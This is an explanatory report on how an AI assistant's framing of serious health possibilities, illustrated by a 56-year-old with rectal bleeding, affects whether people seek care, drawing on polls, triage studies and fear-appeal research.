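# How an AI assistant's framing of serious health possibilities affects whether people seek help

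## When an assistant must tell someone a symptom may be serious

People who notice a new symptom have to decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor, or wait. Many now first ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Sometimes an honest answer has to include a possibility, such as cancer or a stroke, that is unlikely but too dangerous to leave out. How the assistant raises that possibility may affect whether the person gets care.

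In the latest US polls, about one adult in six uses AI to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults for its March poll, *Use of AI For Health Information and Advice*. It found that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, and that 16% had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek medical care. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports similar results from a June survey of 3,488 adults, of whom 34% use chatbots for health, 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. An assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks told PBS that she regularly asks ChatGPT and Copilot whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment.

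More people are using AI for health information, including older adults. In a later poll, *Use of Social Media and AI For Health Information and Advice*, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults did so monthly, up from 17% two years before. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 32% of people aged 50 to 64 use chatbots for health. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, an age group in which serious disease is more likely.

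Polls give less evidence about whether people seek care after consulting AI. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) gives results from a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 59% said they like to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 84% still saw a provider, but 14% had skipped a visit they would otherwise have made because of what the AI told them. The survey did not measure whether those visits were needed, so the 14% may include both people who safely stayed at home with a cold and people who had a tumour and should have seen a doctor.

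### One symptom, four replies

In a hypothetical case, a 56-year-old in England tells an assistant that they have had blood in their stool for three weeks. The bleeding is light, and they have noticed no other symptoms.

The NHS, the UK's public health service, lists piles and anal fissures (small tears) among the common causes of rectal bleeding, but warns that bleeding is sometimes a sign of bowel cancer, which is easier to treat if found early. In *Predictive values for different cancers and inflammatory bowel disease*, Herbert, Rafiq and colleagues (2021) followed 235,094 UK patients, with a median age of 56, who had seen a GP about rectal bleeding. Within a year, 3.2% of the men and 2.5% of the women were diagnosed with any kind of cancer. Most of these were cancers of the colon or rectum, which were found in about 2 in every 100 patients. Inflammatory bowel disease, a long-term inflammation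 of the gut, was about as common as cancer.

However, those patients had already decided to see a doctor. In *Predictive values of colorectal cancer alarm symptoms in the general population*, Rasmussen, Haastrup and colleagues (2019) surveyed Danes aged 40 and over, including those who had not consulted anyone. Of the 1,378 who reported blood in the stool, eight (0.6%) had bowel cancer within 12 months. With only eight cases, the true figure could plausibly be half that or nearly double. Someone asking an assistant probably falls between the Danish and British samples, since they are worried enough to ask but have not yet gone to a doctor.

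The next step for them is clearer than the diagnosis. The NHS has advised people to see a GP if they have had blood in their stool for three weeks. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends a faecal immunochemical test (FIT) for people aged 50 and over with unexplained rectal bleeding. The test measures traces of blood in a stool sample, and the result helps the GP decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. NICE advises GPs to offer it even to people whose last routine screening test was negative.

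Here are four replies an assistant might give, all invented and all resting on these facts:

- Cancer first: "Three weeks of blood in your stool can be a sign of bowel cancer. About 2 in 100 people who see a GP about bleeding learn within a year that they have it, and it is easier to treat early. Piles, a small tear or inflammatory bowel disease can also cause bleeding. A GP can arrange a stool test."
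- Reassurance first: "Try not to worry. Piles and small tears are common causes, and about 98 in 100 people who see a GP about bleeding get no diagnosis of bowel cancer in the next year. Inflammatory bowel disease is another possibility. A GP can arrange a stool test, and bowel cancer is easier to treat early."
- Every cause: "Possible causes include piles, anal fissure, ulcerative colitis, Crohn's disease, colon cancer and rectal cancer. About 2 in 100 people who see a GP about bleeding get a diagnosis of bowel cancer within a year. It is easier to treat early. A GP can arrange a stool test."
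- Test first: "You need a stool test, because three weeks of bleeding at 56 should have an explanation. Often it is piles or a small tear. Some people have inflammatory bowel disease, and about 2 in 100 who see a GP about bleeding get a diagnosis of bowel cancer within a year, which is easier to treat early. Ring your GP surgery tomorrow, say you are 56 and have had blood in your stool for three weeks, and ask for a FIT."

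None of the four contains a false statement. They differ in framing: how a reply presents a possibility (its wording, order, numbers, emphasis and next step) when the underlying facts are the same. A hurried reader of the reassuring version could stop after "Try not to worry". Only the last version gives the user words to use on the telephone. (A real reply would also list the signs that change the advice. The NHS tells people to get an urgent appointment or call 111 for black or dark red stools, and to go to A&E for bleeding that does not stop.)

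Real replies are usually longer than these, which can make them harder to act on. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT in May 2026. It replied with advice to sit down and sip water, a long list of signs that call for an ambulance, a list of common causes and, at the end, the questions whose answers would have determined what to do. All of it was medically relevant, but Hua and colleagues argue that a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in it.

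### Appropriate care, which is not always more care

Help-seeking means contacting a professional or a service about a health concern, not just intending to. Triage is deciding how urgently a person needs care and from which service. The resulting level of care, from self-care at home to an ambulance, is called the disposition. For the 56-year-old, the right disposition is a GP appointment and a stool test. Telling them to wait and see whether the bleeding clears up would be under-triage, meaning advice less urgent than the case needs, and sending them to A&E tonight would be over-triage. Assistants make both errors. In one study that Hua and colleagues cite, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases fit for home care.

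The number of people an assistant gets to a doctor is a poor measure of its quality, because an assistant that answered every message with "go to A&E" would score highest while being useless to most people and harmful to some. Hua and colleagues point to research linking crowded emergency departments with delays and worse outcomes for patients, and to the alarm fatigue that hospital staff develop when too many alerts turn out to be false. The harm from under-triage is less visible. Rasmussen and colleagues quote five-year survival of 90% for bowel cancer that doctors catch while it is still localised, and 10% once it has spread to distant organs.

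The stool test shows that care can be appropriate without being the most intensive available. NICE's committee preferred it to sending everyone with rectal bleeding straight for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, because colonoscopy capacity is limited and the test shows who most needs one. Digby, Nobes and colleagues (2025), in *Combining faecal haemoglobin, iron deficiency anaemia status and age*, reviewed 34,647 results from patients with bowel symptoms in one Scottish region. About 77% fell below the referral threshold. Bowel cancer was found within two years in 0.3% of those patients, compared with 6.2% of those at or above the threshold. The test would therefore show that our 56-year-old's risk is either very low or high enough to clearly justify a colonoscopy, though most people in the higher-risk group don't have cancer.

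Bleeding that continues after a low result still needs attention. NICE asks for "safety netting", which means arrangements to follow up people with low results and people who never return the sample. The second group is relevant here because they sought help but did not complete the next step.

### From advice to care

Several things have to go right before a user gets a test result. The assistant has to judge the urgency correctly and state it. The user has to understand the reply, believe it, decide to act, and then do so. Finally, the health service has to provide the test. The table follows 1,000 people in the position of the 56-year-old. All its probabilities are invented, and each is the chance that someone who has completed every step above will complete that one.

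| Step | Invented chance | People remaining of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant judges the urgency correctly | 90% | 900 |
| Reply states it clearly | 90% | 810 |
| User understands it | 85% | 689 |
| User believes it applies to them | 85% | 585 |
| User intends to contact the GP | 85% | 497 |
| User contacts the GP | 70% | 348 |
| User receives the test | 90% | 313 |

No step looks disastrous, yet fewer than a third of the people reach the end, because the losses multiply:

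0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.31

Perfect medical judgement by the assistant would raise the final number only from 313 to 348. Raising the share of people who intend to seek help and then actually phone from 70% to 85% would raise it to about 380. The difference between what people say they will do and what they do is called the intention–behaviour gap, and a study that ends by asking "would you see a doctor?" cannot detect it.

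A new framing can also help at one step and hurt at another. Suppose that mentioning cancer first raises belief from 85% to 95%, but frightens some people into putting off the call, so that action falls from 70% to 60%. The final number drops to 300. An experimenter who measured only belief would wrongly conclude that the new framing worked better.

The arithmetic simplifies in two ways. First, people rarely seek care in a single sequence of steps. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries of their use of AI for four weeks. They went back to the assistant at many points, from making sense of a symptom through the consultation to follow-up. Second, the table leaves out people who would have rung the GP anyway, or who go because a partner insists. An assistant deserves credit only for the difference between what people do after the conversation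 and what they would have done without it. That difference can be negative if a soothing reply persuades someone who was about to call to stay at home.

### Three views of what the assistant should do

One view is that the assistant should state the danger plainly, as the cancer-first reply does. People cannot act on a risk they have not taken in, and on this view, softening the word "cancer" or leaving it until the fourth sentence mostly protects the reader's mood while putting their health at risk.

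Others hold that a warning's usefulness depends on the step that comes with it, because someone who is frightened and does not know whom to call or what to ask for may do nothing. They think the assistant should pair every serious possibility with an action the person can carry out, as the test-first reply does.

The remaining view is that assistants should warn less. Its supporters can still agree that a 56-year-old with three weeks of bleeding should get a warning rather than the reassuring reply. They object to replies like the one to the dizzy user, which listed reasons to call an ambulance to someone who may only have skipped lunch. They argue that people who see enough of these replies will either go to hospital unnecessarily or stop reading the warnings.

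These disagreements are partly about values, such as how candid an assistant should be and how much needless worry is acceptable for the sake of one early diagnosis. But much of the disagreement is about facts. Does a more frightening message get people with real symptoms to a doctor sooner, or does it make some of them avoid the subject? If suggesting a next step helps, does it bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or only make the visit easier for those who were going anyway? It also matters how often assistants' warnings are wrong, and whether a false alarm makes someone ignore a later warning that is right. Researchers also need to check whether the framing that makes the most people say they will see a doctor also makes the most people go.

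## The case for stating the danger plainly

A famous experiment on tooth brushing seemed to show that frightening people backfires, so anyone who wants assistants to name dangers plainly has to address it. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups each heard a different recorded version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, and the fourth was a control. All three versions gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described the same dangers factually, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them.

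The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it and a week later. They learned the facts equally well from all three versions, but those who heard the minimal version followed the advice most, and the strong version produced no significant change in how students looked after their teeth. The minimal group was also the most resistant when the students later heard arguments against the lecture. Janis and Feshbach thought that strong fear leaves people tense, and that if the advice does not relieve the tension, they start to ignore the threat or play it down.

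If that result held for symptoms, more people like the 56-year-old with rectal bleeding might get tested after reading the reassuring reply than after reading the one that begins with cancer.

### What later experiments found

*Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions to Fear* (Stern, 1970) reviewed the 1960s experiments on frightening health messages. In most of them, including experiments on tetanus jabs, smoking and dental hygiene, stronger fear improved people's attitudes to the advice and strengthened their intention to follow it. The effect on behaviour was less consistent. In two studies, more people got a tetanus jab after the more frightening message. In a third it made no difference, and in a study of chest X-rays the milder message worked better.

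The gap between intending and doing is easy to overlook. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* (Stuteville, 1970) cites an experiment by Leventhal, Singer and Jones as showing that high fear persuaded more Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots. Stern lists what appears to be the same experiment among those in which fear strengthened intentions but did not change the number of shots taken.

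Stuteville, who taught marketing, suggested that the results conflicted because fear works when a single act removes the danger and the person doesn't have to give up a treasured habit. Shoppers stopped buying cranberries almost overnight after a cancer scare in the late 1950s, while smokers kept smoking despite much worse news. He also pointed out that high-school students know bad brushing rarely leads to the horrors in the 1953 lecture. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but a later meta-analysis supports his claim about single acts. Ringing a GP and sending off a stool sample are much closer to single acts, like getting a jab, than to giving up a habit like smoking.

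Researchers argued for decades about whether more fear makes a message more persuasive. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* (Boster and Mongeau, 1984) still cited some experiments in which more fear helped, some in which it hurt and some in which it made no difference.

### The 2015 meta-analysis

The best evidence for plain warnings comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined the results of experiments on fear appeals, meaning messages that describe a threat to persuade people to protect themselves. It included only experiments that varied how much fear the message depicted, had a comparison group, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The comparison group could get a less frightening message, a neutral one or none. The researchers considered 430 reports, of which 127 met these criteria and had usable statistics. Those 127 reports contained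 248 separate samples and 27,372 people.

The average effect was small, at d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the more frightening message would be closer to what the message recommended about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

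For a yes-or-no outcome, such as phoning a doctor, d can be turned into an odds ratio with the same conversion that Tannenbaum and colleagues used:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × 0.29) ≈ 1.7

If 20 in 100 people would have acted after the milder message, about 30 would act after the stronger one. If 50 would have acted, about 63 would. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, claimed more in the University of Illinois news release *There is something to fear* (2015), saying that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". That is hard to reconcile with the paper, because an odds ratio of 1.7 cannot double a probability, whatever the starting point. In the same release, she called the effect small and warned against treating fear appeals as a panacea.

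A small effect can still matter when the disease is deadly. Of the 1,000 imaginary people with rectal bleeding in the previous section, 313 ended up with a test. Suppose plainer wording had an effect of d = 0.29 on whether those who intended to call their GP did so. The share who called would rise from 70% to about 80%, and 357 people would get the test. At a rate of 2 in 100, about one of the 44 extra people tested would have bowel cancer. Supporters of plain warnings have this in mind when they say that softening leads to deaths. They infer those deaths by assuming that wording has an effect of this size on phone calls and that the one extra patient would otherwise have gone too late.

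The effects also varied widely between studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for features that went with bigger effects, including three parts of the message. Severity is how bad the outcome would be. Susceptibility is how likely the reader is to experience it. In one study, researchers told some women that one in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and told others the same thing but added "You also run that risk!" An efficacy statement tells people that the recommended action works or that they can do it.

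| Kind of study | Samples | Average d (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy statement included | 92 | 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) |
| No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) |
| One-time action | 82 | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Repeated action | 166 | 0.21 (0.14 to 0.29) |
| Severity and susceptibility both stressed | 78 | 0.39 (0.28 to 0.50) |
| Susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 (0.08 to 0.79) |
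| Severity only | 125 | 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33) |
| Neither | 17 | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.27) |

Effects were also slightly larger in samples with more women. Messages that urged people to get checked for a disease did about as well as those that urged prevention (0.35 against 0.27, with overlapping intervals). These findings suggest that a warning about rectal bleeding should work well, because the disease is severe, the reader has a symptom of it, and the advice is to have one test. But the comparisons are only correlations across studies, and Tannenbaum and colleagues note that experiments on one-time actions may differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

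High fear did not have a larger average effect than moderate fear. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This fits the plain-warning view fairly well, because its supporters want the assistant to say "bowel cancer" and give the odds, which is closer to the moderate lecture of 1953 than to the strong one. But the interval is wide enough to include a loss as large as the average gain.

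### The claim that fear never backfires

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire, a finding that supporters of plain warnings often cite. It means that when the researchers sorted the samples by type of message, behaviour and audience, no group had an average effect clearly below zero.

In some individual studies, frightening messages backfired, sometimes badly. The chest X-ray experiment that Stern mentions has an effect of −1.57 in the collection among its 52 smokers, who presumably had the most reason to get an X-ray. A 1954 report by Janis and Feshbach has an effect of −0.68 among anxious students and −0.14 among calmer ones. With 248 samples, many of them tiny, some large negative results will turn up by chance. Fear could also put off some groups of people, which an average over many kinds of people would not reveal.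 But the evidence rules out the lesson many people took from 1953, that frightening messages generally make things worse.

### Would it work for an assistant?

The experiments differ from a conversation about symptoms in several ways, starting with what the researchers compared. Simpson (2017), in *Appeal to fear in health care*, objects that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared frightening messages with milder messages or none, and never with a different approach, such as telling people the risk and building their confidence that they can act. Comparing stronger and milder messages is relevant to an assistant, which has to choose between them every time it mentions cancer. But when a study had several possible comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred the one that got no message. Their average of 0.29 therefore mixes the effect of learning about a danger with the effect of how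 the message describes it. The four replies to the 56-year-old contain the same facts, so the difference between their effects is probably smaller than 0.29. The figure is a better guide to the effect of leaving the danger out altogether.

The researchers combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which Simpson also criticises, but they analysed each separately too and report that the results were consistent. For messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility, the interval for behaviour alone was 0.24 to 0.63, which is good evidence that such messages change what people do. For messages that stressed only severity, it was −0.08 to 0.42, so describing how terrible a disease is without telling people that they might have it may not get them to act.

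A harder problem is that about four in five samples measured the outcome on the same day as the message, while someone with three weeks of bleeding may not be able to reach their GP surgery until Monday. More recent research adds little evidence about what people do later. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review, covers 54 articles, but only one measured behaviour. In that study, a flipchart with a fear appeal led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

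The average participant was 23, and 145 of the 248 samples consisted of university students. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable difference between students and other people, which supporters can fairly cite. But they judged this by whether the confidence intervals overlapped, and overlap is a weak reason to treat two results as equal. The average effect was 0.34 for students and 0.14 for the general population. For cancer prevention, the average effect was 0.16, and its confidence interval just included zero.

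Few of these people had a symptom. Most were hearing about a danger that might reach them one day, whereas someone who asks an assistant about blood in their stool is already worried. Stuteville describes a model by the psychologist William McGuire in which fear persuades people who start out unconcerned and gets in the way for people who are already concerned. One small study in the meta-analysis comes closer to the assistant's situation. Smalec and Klingle gave messages to people with bulimia and asked whether they had sought help as a result. Without an efficacy statement the more threatening message did worse (d = −0.60), and with one it did much better (d = 1.40). Each figure rests on 22 people, so neither is worth much alone, but they are a reason not to assume that results from healthy students apply to people who are ill. (Research on why people with symptoms delay, which comes later,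 is more direct evidence.)

Supporters can reasonably reply that the 56-year-old has probably thought of cancer already, and that a reply naming it and giving the figure of 2 in 100 may be less frightening than what they had imagined. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, separate the threat in a message from the fear a person feels, and cite a study of HIV adverts in which only two thirds of the fear appeals frightened anyone. They also argue that fear may persuade by rising and then falling in the same person, a pattern that the usual comparison between groups cannot detect. When they reanalysed data on a flu-vaccination message, the rise and fall of people's fear predicted how far the message persuaded them. A conversation may be better than a poster at raising fear and then easing it, because the person can ask how likely the danger is and get an answer. This is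 plausible, but experiments designed to make calm people afraid cannot show whether it works on people who are already afraid.

### The argument from honesty

Another argument for plain warnings does not depend on effect sizes. The person asked what the bleeding could be. They will live with the consequences of waiting, and they know things the assistant doesn't, such as that their father had bowel cancer or that they are about to go abroad for two months. A 2% chance may mean something different to them than to the average patient. An assistant that plays down the possibility to keep them calm makes part of their decision for them without telling them.

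The same argument limits how alarming a warning can be. Simpson holds that an appeal to fear is legitimate only when its claims are true and the fear it creates is proportionate to them. His examples of illegitimate appeals include the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and chiropractors who frighten people into treatment with no evidence behind it. A reply telling the 56-year-old only that bleeding can mean bowel cancer, and that bowel cancer often kills once it has spread, would be true but still fail Simpson's test, because it leaves out how unlikely that diagnosis is.

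The reassuring reply mentions both bowel cancer and the stool test, but its true sentences can still mislead because of the order they come in. An assistant can foresee that some people will read only the soothing first line.

People who would rather not hear the word "cancer" are a harder case. If someone says so, the assistant can respect that and still tell them that they need a stool test soon. Most people won't say so in advance, so the assistant has to guess. Supporters of plain warnings want it to assume that a person who asks wants to know, because someone who hears more than they wanted can still choose what to do about it. Honesty still doesn't require mentioning cancer first. The test-first reply mentions it in the third sentence, with the same odds, after telling the person what they need to do.

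## The case for pairing every warning with a next step

Someone who reads that three weeks of bleeding can mean bowel cancer may be in danger and is probably frightened. They can ring the GP about the bleeding, or they can ease the fear, at least for the evening, by thinking about something else. People who want assistants to pair every warning with a next step believe that readers' choice depends on whether they can see anything useful to do. If they are right, a warning on its own wastes a chance to help and may even keep some people away from the doctor.

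### Why a warning might fail

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. In this theory, people who receive a warning judge both the threat and the recommended response. The threat seems greater the more severe they think the harm would be and the more likely they think it is to happen to them. The response seems better if they believe that it would reduce the threat (response efficacy) and that they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Rogers also included the benefits of doing nothing and the drawbacks of acting.

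The 56-year-old with rectal bleeding knows that bowel cancer is serious and, because of the bleeding, thinks they might have it. Waiting spares them from describing their stools to a receptionist, but ringing for an appointment might catch a cancer early enough to treat. The theory predicts that they will want to ring if the danger seems real and ringing seems both effective and feasible, which means they believe that treatment works and that they can get an appointment.

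Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, builds on Rogers and covers fear in more detail. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* (Koehler, Brockamp and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's steps. People first judge the threat. If it seems trivial, they feel no fear and do nothing. If it seems serious, they become afraid, feel an urge to act, and consider whether anything they could do would help. Those who think something would help try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear.

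The 56-year-old could end up in any of these positions. After the reassuring reply, they may decide they have piles and stop reading before they take in the offer of a stool test. After the cancer-first reply, they may be alarmed, remember a colleague whose bowel cancer was treated early and who recovered, and ring the GP in the morning. Or they may be just as alarmed but think bowel cancer always kills, so a test could only bring bad news. Or they may think the test is worthwhile but that they will never get through the surgery's phone queue. Either belief could be enough to make them try to control their fear instead of dealing with the danger.

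People might control their fear by denying the problem ("it was the beetroot"), playing it down ("everyone bleeds a bit at my age"), or closing the chat and no longer looking in the toilet bowl. They might also turn on whoever delivered the warning. Simpson notes that in 1953 Janis and Feshbach listed aggression towards the communicator among the reactions to frightening messages. A chatbot is an easy target because most people have heard that chatbots get things wrong.

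The model could explain why decades of experiments on fear disagreed. If more fear helps people who feel able to act and puts off people who don't, a study that includes both groups may find no effect. But this flexibility makes the model hard to refute. In *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, the perceived threat did not predict people's intentions. The researchers suggested that everyone may already have been worried enough for extra worry to make no difference, or that people may have been moving between controlling the danger and controlling the fear. Both are possible, and someone who has been bleeding for three weeks may well be too worried already for more worry to help. But to test the model, researchers have to vary efficacy as well as threat.

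### The tetanus experiment

The classic evidence for adding a next step comes from the Yale tetanus experiment that Stuteville and Stern described differently. According to the consultancy Anecdote, students received one of two booklets with the same information about the vaccine, one describing tetanus dispassionately and the other dramatically. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, also varied the advice, giving some students a general recommendation to have the jab and others a specific plan for doing so.

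Stern's account was the accurate one. Fear strengthened students' intentions but did not get more of them vaccinated, whereas the specific plan led to a statistically significant increase in vaccinations.

However, the plan was not enough by itself. Leventhal and colleagues found that students also needed some fear before they acted, although it made no difference whether that fear was high or low. This supports adding a step to the warning rather than replacing the warning with it. A reply telling the 56-year-old to ring the GP and ask for a FIT, without giving a reason, might work no better than the plan did on its own, though people who type a symptom into an assistant are usually somewhat afraid already.

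This was one experiment, on one jab, at a university where the jab was free and close by. (Later trials of planning prompts, which this report covers along with other next steps, are a better guide to how much a plan adds.)

### Does fear backfire when people feel unable to act?

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reviewed the studies in earlier meta-analyses and searched for others. To test the theory properly, they kept only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour.

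In those six, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Efficacy had an effect only when threat was high, but that effect was much larger (d = 0.71). With the conversion used in the previous section, if 50 in 100 frightened people would have acted without the efficacy message, about 78 would act with it. Peters and colleagues concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless pilot studies show that the intervention raises efficacy.

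Across eight comparisons that looked at threat alone, ignoring efficacy, the average effect on behaviour was 0.11, which chance could easily explain. When efficacy was low, the estimate was −0.31, which *Reactions to threatening health messages* (ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes as almost significant. If this negative effect were real, a stronger warning would cut the number of people who act from 50 in 100 to about 36. An assistant that tells people about cancer without offering a next step would then be doing serious harm.

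But six studies are very few, and in a version of the same analysis with seven comparisons, the estimate under low efficacy shrinks to −0.14. These results neither establish nor rule out a harmful effect.

Researchers have seldom run the experiments that would settle whether warnings work better with a next step. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a review of messages about vaccination, covers 18 studies, of which 13 neither measured efficacy nor tried to change it. On average, the messages made people feel slightly more at risk (d = 0.16) but had no reliable effect on intentions (0.14, interval −0.07 to 0.35). The theory would predict a weak result if many readers doubted that they could do anything useful, but these studies can't show whether readers had that doubt.

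### The argument over cigarette packs

In 2018 Gerjo Kok and colleagues argued that frightening pictures on cigarette packs do not work. According to Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they reasoned that no convincing experiment had shown that fear changes health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Seven commentaries followed in the same journal.

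Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) answered with their own trial in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*. They randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in two US cities to carry packs with either pictorial warnings or the existing text warnings for four weeks. Smokers with pictorial warnings were more likely to try to quit and to stop for at least a week. The packs carried no quit-line number or other message about self-efficacy. Brewer and colleagues found that the pictures worked by making people feel afraid, disgusted and sad.

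This is strong evidence that a warning can change behaviour without an efficacy message, but it is weaker evidence about assistants. A pack-a-day smoker saw the warning about 600 times during the trial, each time with a cigarette within reach, whereas the 56-year-old might read about bowel cancer once, at eleven at night, when the surgery is closed.

Brewer and colleagues also took up Tannenbaum and colleagues' distinction between a strong and a weak hypothesis about what happens without an efficacy message. The strong hypothesis is that fear backfires, and the weak one is that it works less well or not at all. Their side-by-side comparison of the two meta-analyses is below, with an asterisk marking each effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

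| Meta-analysis and outcome | Comparisons | Effect of fear with efficacy (d) | Effect of fear without it (d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, attitudes | 110 | 0.39* | 0.14* |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, intentions | 161 | 0.40* | 0.27* |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues, behaviour | 70 | 0.43* | 0.14 |
| Peters and colleagues, behaviour | 7 | 0.40* | −0.14 |
| Peters and colleagues, behaviour | 6 | 0.31* | −0.31 |

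Brewer and colleagues say that all five rows support the weak hypothesis, and that fear appeals without efficacy statements "do not backfire". The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong, because an estimate of −0.31 from six studies is compatible with both no effect and substantial harm. Even in the larger meta-analysis, fear appeals without an efficacy message have no clear effect on behaviour. The case for bare warnings looks much better when the outcome is people's stated intentions.

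The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Brewer and colleagues agreed that efficacy messages should accompany frightening ones whenever possible. According to Koehler and colleagues, Kok's group proposed in reply that everyone work together to find out what most strongly determines each behaviour and how best to change it.

In most conversations with an assistant, the strong and weak hypotheses lead to the same advice, because adding a next step takes only a sentence or two. They differ when no good step is available. Suppose an American with the same bleeding says that they have no insurance and can't pay for a doctor. On the strong hypothesis, naming cancer might make this person avoid the subject, while on the weak one the warning would probably do little but wouldn't hurt. Either way, the assistant should look harder for a step the person can manage, such as a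 low-cost clinic. If it finds none, the argument from honesty still applies, since the person asked what the bleeding could be.

Koehler and colleagues studied a programme that gave pupils plenty to fear and less help with acting. School classes in Germany spent a day in a trauma hospital, following the route of a seriously injured patient from the ambulance to physiotherapy. The researchers compared 330 pupils who went with 244 who did not. Most measures improved slightly right after the visit, but only one improvement was still statistically significant four to five months later. Self-efficacy was among the predictors of how pupils behaved in traffic, but the day affected those predictors only briefly at best. Few classes were assigned at random, so the comparison is rough, but the results fit the idea that the effect of a frightening experience fades if it leaves people no more confident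 about what to do.

### Which part of the next step matters

"Ring your GP tomorrow and ask for a FIT" gives people an action and a way to start, but no information about how good the test is. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) tried to separate these kinds of information, which earlier meta-analyses had mostly lumped together. They collected 158 comparisons of a frightening message with a milder one or none, involving 19,736 people. Most came from the 2015 meta-analysis, which Albarracín had also worked on, so the paper examines much of the same evidence more closely.

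The researchers then coded what each message told people. A message had positive response efficacy information if it said the recommended action works, for example that condoms can prevent HIV infection. It had positive self-efficacy information if it told readers they could take the action or taught them how. Of the messages for people with bulimia mentioned in the previous section, one kind told readers that talking to someone would be easy, and the other warned that it would be "pretty difficult to admit to some stranger".

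| What the frightening message told people | Comparisons | Average effect (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The action works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| The action may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| You can do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about whether you can do it | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is hard to do | 10 | 0.09 |

Frightening messages that said the recommended action works had about twice the effect of those that didn't. If 50 in 100 people would have acted on a mild message, about 58 would act on a frightening one that doesn't say whether the action works, and about 65 on one that says it does. Telling people they were able to take the action made no detectable difference. Bigsby and Albarracín recommend always including a statement that the action works.

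These are comparisons between studies, and messages that explain why the action works may also be better written in other ways. So Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at the 19 comparisons in which researchers varied efficacy information within the same experiment. Adding it to a frightening message had a large effect (d = 0.79), close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues found. However, some of the comparison groups had read that the action was difficult or ineffective, which a sensible assistant wouldn't say about a stool test. Leaving out efficacy information should do less damage. Messages about response efficacy alone (0.73) did about as well as messages about both kinds of efficacy (0.81).

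This fits poorly with the theories of Rogers and Witte, which hold that people need to believe both that the action works (response efficacy) and that they can do it (self-efficacy). Earlier evidence fit the theories better. A 2000 meta-analysis by Witte and Allen found the most behaviour change after strong fear appeals with high-efficacy messages, and the most defensiveness after strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages. It also found that statements about self-efficacy were associated with about as much behaviour change as statements about response efficacy (0.25 and 0.26).

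The newer result is a weak reason to drop self-efficacy from the theories, though. Of the 44 comparisons with positive self-efficacy information, 37 also told people that the action works. Only the other seven, with about 500 people, tested encouragement by itself. Only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy and measured intentions or behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín also pooled intentions with behaviour. In the tetanus experiment, the specific plan made a difference when students had to go and get the jab, and an effect like that could easily be hidden in an average based mostly on intentions.

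The explanation may also be simpler. Most people in their fifties have rung a GP many times, so telling them they can do it tells them nothing new. They are much less likely to know what a FIT is or whether they can trust the result. If so, the assistant should focus on what the person doesn't know, which could be whether the test works or, for another user, how to get an appointment without taking a day off.

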